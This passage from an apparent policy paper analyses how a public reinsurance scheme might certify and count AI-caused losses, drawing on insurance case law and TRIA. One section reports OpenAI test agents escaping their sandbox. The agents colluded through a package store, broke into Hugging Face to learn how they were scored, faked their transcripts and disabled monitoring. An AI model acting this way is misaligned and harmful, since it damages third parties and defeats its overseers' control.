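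A statute could count AI that attackers use to find or exploit a flaw, but not AI that researchers use to find and report one. This rule would exclude some of the losses that worry insurers most. Howard (2026), in *PHP Security Flaws Highlight Potential Systemic Risk Aggregation for Cyber Insurers*, reports that the rating agencies AM Best and Moody's and the risk analysis firm CyberCube all think AI is speeding up the discovery of flaws and making simultaneous claims more likely. But attacks that people carry out with ordinary software are better suited to a cyber scheme, which would not have to trace how each flaw was found.

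### Nothing, $4 billion or $6 billion?

Suppose criminals use AI to attack a payroll service with thousands of business customers, and insurers owe $6 billion. Without AI, the criminals would still have attacked and caused $2 billion of insured losses. Leaving deductibles and thresholds aside, the public layer could count any of three amounts.

| Loss that counts | Rule | What officials must establish |
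|---|---|---|
| Nothing | AI must have been necessary for the attack, or its dominant cause | Whether the criminals would have attacked without AI |
| $4 billion | Only the loss that AI added counts | How much damage the attack would have done without AI |
| $6 billion | The whole loss counts if AI contributed materially | What AI did in the actual attack |

The argument for counting none of the loss is that this was a criminal attack in which AI was a tool. Insurers already sell cover for such attacks, and agreeing to reinsure AI does not commit a government to reinsuring all crime. Officials would need evidence of the criminals' plans and skills, such as messages from before they had AI or earlier attacks of the same kind. The rule is hard to defend in this example, however, because AI tripled the loss, and the extra $4 billion may be the part that private insurers could not bear.

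Counting $4 billion best matches the public layer's purpose. It also seems fairest if AI developers pay for the scheme, because they would not be covering losses that would have happened without their products. But officials would have to estimate the cost of an attack that never took place. If one expert estimated $1 billion and another $4 billion, the amount that counts would be $5 billion under the first estimate and $2 billion under the second.

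Officials would then have to divide the $4 billion among insurers. Suppose an insurer owes $600 million in claims and has a $450 million deductible. If two-thirds of every claim counts, its total is $400 million, which is below the deductible, so it receives nothing. If the whole loss counts, it has $150 million above the deductible. Officials could instead try to identify which customers the criminals would have reached without AI, but then one insurer might recover everything and another nothing, for reasons neither could have predicted.

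*Arch* gives some support to counting the full $6 billion. The Court overruled *Orient-Express* (2010), in which the insurer of a hurricane-damaged hotel in New Orleans had successfully argued that it did not owe for business the hotel would have lost anyway because of the damage to the city. Clifford Chance's *Supreme Court's application of causation principles has wide implications* (2021) explains that insurers can no longer reduce a claim because uninsured perils with the same underlying origin would have caused the loss anyway. The payroll attack with AI and the attack without it would both originate with the same criminals. But the $2 billion attack without AI is imaginary, unlike the damage to New Orleans, and a legislature need not follow a court's reading of commercial policies.

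If all losses from an attack counted, officials would need evidence only of the attack that took place, mainly logs of what the AI did. But the rule would treat a small AI contribution like a large one. If the attack would have cost $5.9 billion without AI, taxpayers could have to reinsure $6 billion because AI added $100 million.

Requiring AI to have added at least half the loss would exclude that case but not the payroll attack, where AI added two-thirds. The attack would still qualify if the loss without AI were as high as $3 billion, so an expert who estimated that loss at $1 billion and one who estimated it at $2.5 billion would agree that the attack qualifies. An estimate close to $3 billion would still be disputed, because whether the whole $6 billion qualifies would depend on it. The statute could make such disputes rarer by presuming that the loss qualifies once there is log evidence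 of a material AI contribution, unless there is clear evidence that AI added less than half.

The $4 billion estimate could still be useful later, when the government recovers its money. The scheme could reinsure the whole $6 billion promptly, then use the estimate to divide the surcharges, with AI companies bearing two-thirds and other policyholders one-third. An error at that stage would change who repays the government but wouldn't delay anyone's claim. This seems better than making insurers wait for the estimate.

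### Overlap with terrorism and cyber schemes

An AI-assisted attack could also qualify for another public scheme. The *2026 TRIP Effectiveness Report* (2026), a comment to the Treasury from the Washington think tank FDD, calls for a separate federal program to reinsure cyber losses. Payment would depend on total industry losses and would not require certification. If Congress created both this program and an AI layer, the payroll attack could qualify for both. An attack meant to coerce the government could also qualify for TRIA.

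Without a rule for losses covered by two schemes, an insurer could profit from a disaster. If each scheme paid 80 percent of an insurer's $500 million in losses above its deductible, the insurer would receive $800 million. TRIA prevents this by reducing its payment by whatever other federal programs pay for the same losses. But if both schemes had that rule, each payment would depend on the other. The payments would have to total $400 million, but the rules wouldn't determine whether one scheme paid it all or each paid $200 million. The division matters if AI developers fund one scheme and buyers of cyber insurance fund the other.

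Private insurers have had the same difficulty. In *Gale v Motor Union* (1928), two motor policies each excluded a driver who had cover elsewhere. Read literally, these clauses could have left the driver uninsured. The English court made the insurers share the loss equally, relying on other clauses about dividing claims between policies. A statute could set the shares in advance.

Mutual exclusions could leave a wider gap. Suppose the AI layer excludes cyberattacks and the cyber scheme excludes AI events. If AI and the attackers are both proximate causes of the payroll losses, each exclusion would prevail under the *Wayne Tank* rule, and insurers would receive nothing from either scheme.

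War exclusions could leave another gap. FDD would limit its program to risks that insurers already cover, so it would leave out losses that war exclusions bar. It argues that covering war would force insurers to take on a risk they consider impossible to model. An AI layer that reinsured only what insurers owe would leave out the same losses. TRIA might not help either, because a state attack does not always have the coercive purpose that the Act requires.

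When more than one scheme might cover a loss, it would be better for the first scheme whose conditions are met to pay, and for the schemes to settle the final division among themselves later. A single cap on the combined payment would prevent double recovery until they do. A fixed order of priority would be simplest with terrorism first, AI second and cyber last, so that the broadest scheme covers whatever is left. But insurers could then wait indefinitely for the AI layer to pay, because the Treasury Secretary has no deadline for deciding whether an act was terrorism.

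### Applying the tests to the test case

In the test case, insurers owe $3.5 billion for the three days when criminals had access to the hijacked agent and $2.5 billion for the six days after they lost access. The table applies each rule to the two periods separately.

| Rule in the statute | Days 1 to 3 ($3.5 billion) | Days 4 to 9 ($2.5 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| AI was necessary for the loss | Unclear | Probably |
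| AI was the dominant cause | Probably not | Possibly |
| AI was one proximate cause, with no exclusion for crime | Probably | Yes |
| AI was one proximate cause, with an exclusion for crime | No | Probably not |
| AI contributed materially | Yes | Yes |
| The loss arose out of AI | Yes | Yes |
| No loss counts if crime contributed "in any sequence" | No | No |

For the first three days, the "but for" test depends on whether the criminals had another way to reach so many businesses. They might have compromised an ordinary software supplier, as in the Kaseya attack. The case includes no estimate of what that would have cost, so officials could not calculate how much AI added. From day 4, the agent itself was making the changes, so it is much easier to conclude that AI was necessary. Officials would still have to consider whether ordinary malicious software would also have kept running.

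*Leyland Shipping* is the closest parallel for the later losses. The effects of the hijacking continued after the criminals lost access on day 3, just as the effects of the torpedo continued after the ship reached port. On this view, the hijacking remained a proximate cause of all $6.0 billion. An exclusion for criminal attacks could therefore remove cover for the later losses too, even though the criminals were no longer in control.

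The parallel is weaker if the agent did something new. McDonald's *Proximate cause in insurance law* distinguishes fires that follow an earthquake through a connected sequence from those where another event may have broken the chain. If the logs show that the agent only repeated the criminals' instructions from day 4, the sequence is connected. If the agent chose new targets or devised new kinds of changes, the argument that AI had become the dominant cause is stronger.

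The deployer's conduct could also matter. If its staff needed until day 9 to discover the problem, their delay would probably not break the chain of causation. If they knew on day 4 and left the agent running to avoid losing revenue, a court could find their decision unreasonable enough to be a new cause of the $2.5 billion loss.

Separate cyber and AI schemes could both pay nothing for a $6.0 billion disaster. If the cyber scheme covered the $3.5 billion and the AI scheme the $2.5 billion, and each began to pay at $4 billion, neither loss would be large enough. The losses would also be hard to divide. A business whose systems the agent changed on day 2 and again on day 5 might have one continuous loss of income, and nobody could tell from a log of the agent's actions how much of it belonged to each period.

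## Must the certifier say who was responsible?

Suppose an AI agent switches off the refrigeration at 300 food warehouses. Insurers can count the spoiled food within weeks, and the agent's logs may soon show which commands it sent, but a court might need years to decide whether the developer, the deployer or an intruder was to blame. Officials can rely on the early evidence if they certify only that the event happened, but to name whoever was responsible, they would need some of the same evidence as the court.

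### Paying with or without a culprit

The 2024 proposal from BENS takes the first approach for cyberattacks, since officials would certify only that a large enough attack had occurred. The government would not need to identify a culprit to recover its money, because insurers and their customers would repay the Treasury in full over time. FDD's *How a Government Reinsurance Program Can Accelerate Maturation* (2025) also proposes funding a cyber program through surcharges after a payout.

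The BENS wording still assumes an attack. An AI agent that erases customers' files by mistake hasn't attacked anyone in the ordinary sense, so an AI scheme would have to certify an "event" rather than an attack to include it.

The main argument for naming a responsible party is that surcharges make careful companies pay for careless ones. A developer that expects the state to sue has more reason to secure its agents. Early identification also lets the state make its claim before the company runs out of money. TRIA takes a middle position, because its coercion test requires the certifier to judge the attackers' purpose but not to name them.

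An official finding of responsibility could drive away a company's customers and weaken its defense in court before any judge had heard its side. The company would want to contest the finding, and insurers would have to wait while it did. A company that feared being named would also have a reason to give officials as little evidence as possible.

### The NotPetya litigation

The dispute over the 2017 NotPetya attack shows how long attribution can remain unsettled. The malware reached the drug company Merck through an update to Ukrainian accounting software. It infected about 10,000 of Merck's machines within 90 seconds and more than 40,000 in all, according to the New Jersey Appellate Division's ruling in *Merck & Co., Inc. v. Ace American Insurance Company* (2023). K&L Gates' *After Important Cyber Insurance Victory for Policyholders* (2023) reports that Merck claimed more than $1.4 billion.

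Merck had 26 property policies with combined limits of $1.75 billion above a $150 million deductible. The policies expressly treated corrupted data and software as physical damage, so the loss was covered unless an exclusion applied. The insurers relied on an exclusion for "hostile or warlike action in time of peace or war" by a government, its armed forces or its agents. Their consultant, Kroll, concluded with high confidence that people working for Russia had very likely organized the attack. The American and British governments publicly blamed Russia in February 2018, almost eight months after the attack.

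Merck sued in August 2018, and most of the insurers formally denied coverage later that month. In December 2021, a trial judge ruled for Merck. The insurers knew cyberattacks had become more common but had kept much the same wording for years, so Merck could reasonably expect the exclusion to apply only to traditional warfare.

Many insurers settled. The eight that remained, with $699 million of coverage in dispute, argued on appeal that "hostile" included any government action that reflected ill will. The appeal court rejected this on May 1, 2023. It read the exclusion narrowly, as New Jersey law requires, and held that it applied only to military action. The exclusion did not apply to an attack on a civilian company that supplied accounting software to other civilian companies, whether a government or a private group was behind it. Merck and its insurers disagreed about who was responsible,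 but neither court had to decide.

*International Dairy* (1970), an older case that the court discussed, shows that a judge can sometimes classify an event without identifying who caused it. During the Vietnam War, a parachute flare from an unidentified aircraft burned down a milk plant near Saigon. The judge applied a war exclusion because the flare was obviously part of military operations. A cyberattack offers fewer clues about whether it was a military act. NotPetya displayed a ransom demand, and it also infected major Russian companies, including the oil producer Rosneft.

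The New Jersey Supreme Court agreed to hear the insurers' appeal, but Merck settled with them on undisclosed terms in January 2024, shortly before the argument. The food company Mondelez had already settled its NotPetya case against Zurich in 2022, during the trial. Merck's litigation ended six and a half years after the attack without any court determining who carried it out. A public reinsurance scheme that required a court to determine this would not have paid.

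### Cyber-war clauses at Lloyd's

By then, insurers were rewriting their exclusions. The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents underwriting firms at Lloyd's of London, published four model clauses for cyber policies in November 2021. In August 2022, Lloyd's required stand-alone cyber policies that began or renewed from March 31, 2023 to exclude, at a minimum, state-backed attacks that significantly impair a state's ability to function or its security capabilities. The policies also had to give a robust basis for deciding which state was responsible.

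The 2021 clauses made official attribution the main but not the only factor in deciding whether a state was responsible. Suppose hackers disable France's payment network and a French retailer loses €40 million. The insurer would look first to whether the French government blamed another state. Until the government did so, the insurer would pay nothing and could rely on an "objectively reasonable" inference that a state was responsible. If the government took unreasonably long or never reached a view, the insurer would have to prove from other evidence that a state was responsible.

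Revised clauses from January 2023 dropped the express right to withhold payment in the meantime. In one set, the insurer and the customer consider whatever objectively reasonable evidence they have, which may include a government's statement, and the insurer keeps the burden of proof. The other set omits the attribution wording. Customers of different insurers could therefore get different decisions on coverage for the same attack. FDD says there is still no settled case law on what counts as "cyber war" in insurance.

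Under these clauses, a government that names the culprit could give insurers grounds to deny claims. Suppose insurers expect to owe $5 billion after an attack on AI agents that run hospitals' computer systems, and the certificate names a foreign state. They could deny the claims by citing the certificate as official attribution, leaving the public layer with little to reinsure. BENS would avoid this by having its pool cover attacks that war exclusions remove from private policies. But if a pool paid only for losses that insurers had excluded as acts of war, someone would still have to decide whether each attack was an act of war.

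Autonomous agents make the model clauses harder to apply, because the clauses concern the use of a computer system by or on behalf of a state. If a state hijacks an agent and then loses control of it, and the agent moves on to new victims, it is unclear whether the later damage still counts as part of the state's operation.

### An intrusion with no outside attacker

NotPetya had human attackers, even if no court identified them. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without any person telling them to. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack and had turned off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

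The fullest independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates advanced AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organization. The test, ExploitGym, asks each agent to break into a program through one specified flaw. This is impossible for an estimated 30 to 40 percent of the programs. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and about 1,200 found one another through a shared store of software packages. They used it as a message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files.

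On July 10, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. The next day, the same agent found a way to make Hugging Face's servers reveal private files, and another ran its own code on them. About 700 agents joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored, because they believed that an automated scorer would read their records and reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI was not running that check. Hugging Face cut off the last agents on July 13.

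On July 16, Hugging Face publicly described the intrusion, which involved more than 17,000 automated actions, but it had not identified the source. OpenAI announced on July 21 that its own models were responsible. A certifier who only had to establish that the event happened could therefore have started with Hugging Face's evidence, five days before the public knew whose models were involved.

METR established which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order. About 95 percent of the agents ran on an unreleased research model and about 5 percent on GPT-5.6 Sol. Their reasoning showed that they knew the attack was outside their task. This is strong evidence of what happened, but METR could not say who was at fault. Its agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of the company's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and how training had produced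 the behavior. The agreement also ended the investigation period on July 13, although agents compromised more of OpenAI's own systems after that date.

In September, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that the suit relies on section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code, in force since January 2026, which bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit." Section 1714.46 would help a government recover its money after an AI disaster, but defendants could still dispute causation and foreseeability or blame someone else.

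On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges a public nuisance and unfair business practices. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it alleges, OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. It also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem every major AI lab has identified, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026).

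Some of the evidence on foreseeability comes from OpenAI's own technical report. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI wrote that in late May an internal team saw models reaching the internet from their test environment, and that an alert in June did not stop the evaluation. A court must still decide whether that makes OpenAI liable. Even if California wins, the judgment would not establish how much an insurer could recover. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the state wants penalties, the company's profits from the alleged conduct and changes to its practices. The state is not claiming compensation for Hugging Face.

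### Who holds the evidence

At Hugging Face, one company developed the models, deployed the agents and set their tasks. In a commercial disaster, different parties usually fill these roles, and each holds part of the evidence.

| Party | Evidence it is likely to hold | What it may be unable to show |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Model version, safety tests, and requests and answers that passed through its servers | What the agent did inside a customer's systems |
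| Deployer | The agent's instructions, permissions, access records and actions | Whether the model itself was defective |
| User or customer | Its own requests and approvals, and changes to its systems | Who controlled the agent |
| Attacker | Its identity, plans and tools | Usually out of reach without an arrest or intelligence |

Suppose an agent deletes a retailer's stock records. The retailer can show when the records disappeared, and the deployer can show that its agent sent the command. If someone logged in with a stolen password just before the deletion, the access records may point to an intruder. If no one did, investigators would compare the instructions given to the agent with the model's answers to see whether the deployer had set up the agent badly or the model had failed to follow a sound instruction.

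If a model's weights are open, the developer can't supply its part of this evidence, because anyone can run the model on private computers, where the developer sees neither requests nor answers. A criminal can also modify the model and delete every record of its use. The victim's systems would still show the damage, so officials could certify the event, but they might never learn which model caused it, which would be a problem for a scheme limited to models above a certain size.

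An agent may also combine several models, with one planning the work, another writing code and a third checking it. Investigators must then match records from different suppliers. METR found this hard even within one company, because the agents' transcripts lacked times for individual actions. METR had to reconstruct those times, and it checked its method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 actions.

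Logs can disappear for innocent reasons or because an agent interfered with them. On July 6, before the main attack, OpenAI replaced the package store after a security problem, which erased the messages that agents had left there. Later, some agents learned to make a transcript show one command while they ran another. METR found clear evidence of this in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. All the cases it found were small tests, but it could not rule out more subtle ones. Boone reports, citing California's complaint, that OpenAI disclosed in October that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

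A statute could require deployers to store logs where their agents cannot change them. It should not deny certification just because the logs are missing, since that would punish insurers and customers for the deployer's failure. A court deciding liability could still hold the missing logs against the deployer.

### Reports and outside evaluators

Incident-reporting laws would give officials an early warning, but far from a full account. California's SB 53 gives developers of frontier models 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The report must give the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model, but it does not have to include logs. From January 1, 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to report within 72 hours. The EU's voluntary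 code of practice for general-purpose models sets a deadline of two to 15 days for a first report, depending on the harm.

These deadlines don't help if the incident falls outside the definition. KQED reports that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face intrusion, because nobody died or was injured, the harm was not catastrophic, and the law excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. The Next Web says that Europe's rules may not cover the internal model that carried out most of the intrusion. A disaster large enough for public reinsurance would be more likely to meet the definition, but the state laws require developers to report, and the deployer may have the most useful logs.

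Outside evaluators working inside a company can supply far more detail. METR reached its agreement with OpenAI on July 29, spent six days there over three visits and published its report on August 26. That was 44 days after the last attack on Hugging Face and nearly three months before California sued. METR began with about 285 transcripts and had about 1,300 by the third visit, and the added transcripts led it to revise its findings substantially. A certifier who relied on the first visit would have had about a fifth of the transcripts.

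METR's access also depended on OpenAI's consent. OpenAI chose the dates, supplied the data and could remove any non-public information from the report. METR said the removals did not affect its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. It stood by its findings but acknowledged that it had worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators, and that this had influenced its judgment calls during drafting and redaction. METR also had to leave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, and could not rule out that the model had misled it.

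Evaluators who already worked at a developer could start sooner than METR did, but for certification they would need a legal right to the records and permission to give them to officials. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and open the most serious to deeper investigation, ideally by independent researchers. California's experience suggests that a voluntary arrangement may not be enough. California's complaint alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. But OpenAI could face penalties in that lawsuit, and it might cooperate more readily with a certifier who had no power to assign blame.

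### Applying both positions to the test case

A certifier who did not have to find fault would need to establish that the hijacked software agent made the harmful changes and that insurers owe $6.0 billion. The deployer's logs, customers' records and insurers' reports could supply this evidence. The certificate could cover all nine days. Officials would have to establish when the attackers lost access only if the statute treated losses before and after that point differently.

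If the certificate had to name a responsible party, officials would struggle to name one for the first $3.5 billion, because the attackers are known only to be criminals. Accepting "unknown criminals" would not help the state recover any money. Requiring names could delay payment until police found the attackers, which they might never do. For the $2.5 billion from days 4 to 9, the deployer is an obvious candidate because its agent kept running. But officials would first have to learn when its staff noticed the changes, whether they could have stopped the agent and whether the developer had given them adequate controls.

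The state might also recover very little by naming the deployer. Suppose the public layer pays $2.0 billion of the insured loss, a court later holds the deployer liable for the whole $20 billion economic loss, and the deployer can pay only $700 million. If everyone shares that money in proportion to their losses, the state receives $70 million, insurers and their private reinsurers receive $140 million, and uninsured businesses and the public receive $490 million. Giving the state priority would bring it the full $700 million but leave nothing for those with uninsured losses. Either way, the state would have to recover most of the $2.0 billion through surcharges.

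Some of the recovered money could come from the state itself. If the deployer's liability insurer pays $100 million of the judgment and the public layer reimburses 80 percent, the state gives back $80 million. The statute would need to exclude such payments from the layer. It would also need to specify whether public reinsurance covers the deployer's own losses, since the deployer would otherwise be treated like any other victim under a certificate that ignored fault.

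The certifier should certify the event without assigning fault, and the state should keep its right to sue later. The statute could require the developer and deployer to preserve their records from the first day, and bar anyone from using the certificate as evidence of liability. The state would lose little by waiting to sue, provided it could still claim against the deployer's assets and insurance.

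A certificate of this kind would not settle disputes about exclusions in private policies. Because the attackers were criminals, a cyber-war exclusion should not apply, but insurers might not know that for months. Under the 2021 Lloyd's wording, an insurer that reasonably inferred a foreign state's involvement could withhold payment from its customers, even after officials certified the event.

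## Which losses form one event, and how large must they be?

A public layer for catastrophes needs a minimum loss, and losses often reach that minimum only if officials add them together. Suppose an AI booking agent fails at 900 hotels in March and at another 700 in May. Insurers owe $1.8 billion for the March failures and $1.4 billion for those in May. If the layer covers single events above $3 billion, the state pays only if all these failures count as one event, so insurers would argue that they do. If the layer also capped what it paid for each event, insurers in a much larger disaster would have reason to argue for two events.

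### Grouping by cause, attacker or time

A statute can group losses into one event if they share a cause, come from one attacker, or began within a set number of hours. In his 2025 paper for the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), Nick Leiserson lists well-known cyber incidents that are hard to group. The table applies the first two rules to those incidents.

| Incident | Facts that complicate grouping | Events by common cause | Events by common attacker |
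|---|---|---|---|
| Log4Shell | Many hostile groups exploited one flaw in widely used software | One | Many |
| SolarWinds | One attacker reached many victims, but how much it stole depended partly on each victim and its network | One | One |
| Microsoft Exchange, 2021 | A few state-affiliated groups exploited the flaw first, and many criminals followed | One | Many |
| WannaCry and NotPetya | Two separate outbreaks relied partly on the same leaked hacking tool | Possibly one | Two |

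A common-cause rule suits accidents as well as attacks, but it can combine too many losses if the cause is defined broadly. WannaCry and NotPetya become a single event if the cause is the leaked tool that both used. Similarly, if "the same model" counts as the cause of AI losses, every crime people commit with a popular model in a year could be one event. The rule works better when the statute names a narrower cause, such as one fault, one faulty update or one hijacking.

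Grouping losses by attacker avoids that problem, but it again requires officials to attribute the attack, and it can't be used when an AI system fails without an attacker. It may also be unclear what counts as one attacker. Computer Weekly's *Jaguar Land Rover attack to cost UK £1.9bn, say cyber monitors* links the 2025 attack on the carmaker to a "loosely affiliated" hacking collective. If half of such a group's members attack a bank in June and the other half attack an airline in July, officials could reasonably count one attacker or two.

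In practice, analysts combine the rules. In April 2025, hackers disrupted the British retailers Marks & Spencer and Co-op. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British nonprofit that rates the severity of cyber incidents, treated the two attacks as a single event. National Technology News' *Cyber attacks on M&S and Co-op classified as Category 2 Systemic Event* reports that one group had claimed responsibility for both and that the timing and methods were similar. The Centre left out an attack on Harrods and other retail incidents from the same months.

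Leiserson doubts that any definition of "incident" can capture such distinctions. His paper for FDD proposes a small board of experts in cybersecurity and insurance. Insurers in the program would petition the board, which would decide what types of claim belong to the incident. Its decision would determine whether the incident was large enough for the government to pay and which claims the government would share. The board would also exclude an insurer that had only had a bad year. If one insurer's customers suffer dozens of unrelated ransomware attacks while the rest of the market has a normal year, Leiserson thinks the insurer priced its policies badly and should bear the losses.

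A board can deal with facts that no drafter foresaw. But insurers need to know what the public layer covers when they set premiums, and a board that decides each case afresh tells them only after the disaster. The companies petitioning the board would also be the ones that gain from a wide grouping. Both problems would be smaller if the statute set the grouping rule and the board applied it and published its reasons. Five months after the paper came out, Leiserson wrote in *A Category Three Cyber Hurricane* (2025) that he should have pointed to the Cyber Monitoring Centre instead of suggesting a new panel. He praised the Centre for explaining why it had grouped the two retailers and left out Harrods.

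### UnipolSai v Covéa

Private reinsurers have long used time windows, and in 2024 the English courts decided how one applied to the pandemic. The insurer Covéa covered many children's nurseries, which had to close on March 20, 2020 and stayed closed until July. According to 4 Pump Court's *Property catastrophe excess of loss reinsurance* (2024), Covéa's reinsurance paid for losses above £10 million from each "Loss Occurrence". The contract defined this as "all individual losses arising out of and directly occasioned by one catastrophe". The maximum duration of an occurrence ranged from 72 to 504 hours for perils such as hurricanes, earthquakes and floods, and was 168 hours for anything else.

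The reinsurers, led in the litigation by UnipolSai, argued that a catastrophe had to be sudden and violent and cause property damage. The history of the contract wording partly supports this. Menzies (2024), in *Landmark Commercial Court decision on COVID-19 BI loss aggregation*, explains that older contracts grouped losses by "event". After reinsurers found that a long winter freeze might count as an event, they changed the word to "catastrophe" to limit cover to disasters that were "short, sharp and devastating".

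The High Court judge, Mr Justice Foxton, gave this history little weight because the commentaries were written before insurers commonly covered lost income without physical damage. He did not require a catastrophe to be sudden or violent. BCLP's *The COVID-19 pandemic and catastrophes in reinsurance contracts* reports that he required a "coherent, particular and readily identifiable happening" that can directly cause the individual losses. It must bring a large change for the worse and a "radical discontinuity" with what came before, so that people can tell roughly when it began and ended. Its catastrophic character must also come from more than the size of the losses, so an insurer cannot group a year's unrelated claims as a catastrophe just because the total is ruinous.

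On September 30, 2024, the Court of Appeal upheld Foxton's decision. As 4 Pump Court explains, the arbitrators were entitled to make their judgment about the facts, so the ruling establishes only that the outbreak could be a catastrophe under this wording. Other arbitrators could identify a different catastrophe, and in a related case that Foxton heard at the same time, the arbitrators had decided that it was the government's order to close the premises.

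The argument over the 168 hours is more useful for AI. The reinsurers said that a closed nursery suffers a new loss each day, so only the first week of lost income counted. Covéa replied that each nursery suffered one loss, which first occurred when it closed and included all the income it lost afterwards. The courts agreed with Covéa. If a nursery lost £2,000 a week for 15 weeks, the reinsurers' approach would count £2,000 and the courts' approach would count £30,000. HFW's *Reinsurance, catastrophes and hours clauses* notes that the Court of Appeal found nothing in the clause to support cutting off an individual loss after 168 hours.

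The courts' reasoning was partly practical. Lost income is uneven, since a closed business may save money in one week and face large bills in another. A day-by-day approach would also require accountants to divide every claim. The losses from a single week would rarely exceed £10 million, so the reinsurance would hardly ever have paid for this kind of loss.

Under the ruling, a time window limits which victims count, but not how long each victim's loss may last. If an AI agent corrupted a factory's control software within the window, the factory could count four months of lost production. A factory that the same agent reached an hour after the window closed would count none, unless the contract or statute allowed a second window. In Menzies's example, a hurricane lasts 144 hours under a 72-hour clause, so the insurer must divide the damage into two occurrences, and each must exceed the threshold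 separately.

### A fault that lasts for months

AI may also cause losses that build up slowly. Suppose a developer releases a new version of a model that sets freight prices slightly too low. The 20,000 companies that use it each lose $5,000 a week until the developer finds the fault 26 weeks later. Together they lose $100 million a week, or $2.6 billion in total.

Under a common-cause rule, these losses are one event of $2.6 billion. With a 168-hour window and a day-by-day approach, they become 26 events of $100 million each. On the reasoning in *Covéa*, the whole $2.6 billion could fall within the first window, but only if all 20,000 companies installed the new version in the same week and each suffered one continuous loss. If they installed it gradually over the spring, or if each wrong price was a separate loss, the losses would fall into more than one window.

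An English court probably would not call this fault a catastrophe. Its release and correction give it a clear beginning and end, which Menzies thinks might be enough for some very long-lasting states of affairs to count. But Foxton required more than a large loss, and the size of the total loss is the only catastrophic thing about this fault.

The amount insurers owe also depends on how each company's policy groups losses. Over 26 weeks, a company loses $130,000. If its deductible is $100,000 and the policy treats the fault as one loss, the insurer owes $30,000, or $600 million across all 20,000 companies. If the policy treats each week as a separate loss, no week's loss exceeds the deductible, so the insurer owes nothing and the state has nothing to reinsure.

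The argument for covering slow faults is that their losses are as correlated as those from sudden faults. One objection is that months of small losses give developers, customers and insurers time to notice and act, and public cover could weaken their reasons to do so. A statute could address both concerns by treating all losses from one identified fault as a single event, but closing that event 30 days after the developer or an official warns customers about the fault. If a company ignored the warning and kept using the model, its insurer would cover the later losses without public reinsurance.

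### TRIA's financial terms

After officials group the losses, they must decide whether the total is large enough. TRIA uses five amounts. *The Reauthorization of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002* (Webel, 2025), a Congressional Research Service report, explains them.

| Term | Current amount | Effect | How it has changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification floor | $5 million | The Secretary may not certify an act with smaller losses | The same since 2002; nearly $9 million after inflation |
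| Program trigger | $200 million | The Treasury pays nothing if the year's losses from certified acts are lower | Congress added a trigger in 2005; it reached this level in 2020 |
| Insurer deductible | 20% of an insurer's premiums for eligible types of policy | The insurer bears this much itself | Originally 7% |
| Federal share | 80% of losses above the deductible | The insurer bears the other 20% | Originally 90% |
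| Cap | $100 billion | Neither the Treasury nor insurers that have met their deductibles pay for losses above it | The same since 2002; nearly $180 billion after inflation |

Suppose an insurer collected $4 billion in eligible premiums last year, so its deductible is $0.8 billion. A certified attack costs it $1.3 billion, which is $0.5 billion above the deductible. The Treasury pays 80 percent of that, or $0.4 billion, and the insurer bears the remaining $0.9 billion.

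The certification floor, which a current proposal would raise, applies to each act, while the program trigger applies to total losses for the year. Three certified attacks that cost $80 million each would therefore pass the trigger together. How officials group losses into events matters less under TRIA than under a scheme with a high threshold for each event, because officials who count one attack as two still add both losses to the same total. An AI scheme could copy this combination of a low floor and a yearly total, but it would then pay in a year of many unrelated, moderately bad AI failures, a risk Leiserson wants to leave with insurers.

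The yearly trigger hardly matters to the largest insurers, because about 60 of them have deductibles above $200 million, according to Webel. Sartain (2025) testified for the insurance broker Marsh, in *The Reauthorization of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002*, that the average deductible is about $1.3 billion for insurers with more than $5 billion of capital and about $1.4 million for those with less than $25 million. Sartain warned that a terrorism loss of $100 million to $200 million would hit about 650 smaller insurers disproportionately hard.

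The trigger also creates a cliff. Suppose a regional insurer has a deductible of $10 million and bears all the losses from the year's only certified attack. If the losses are $199 million, the Treasury pays nothing. If they are $201 million, it pays 80 percent of $191 million, or about $153 million. The insurer's survival could then depend on whether one more damaged warehouse counts as part of the event. Raising the government's share gradually, from zero to 80 percent as losses grow from $150 million to $250 million, would lower the stakes of such a dispute.

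Webel puts the market's combined deductibles at about $63 billion, slightly more than the insured losses from the September 11 attacks in 2025 dollars. The Treasury would probably start paying when total insured losses were well below that sum, because an attack would not hit all insurers equally.

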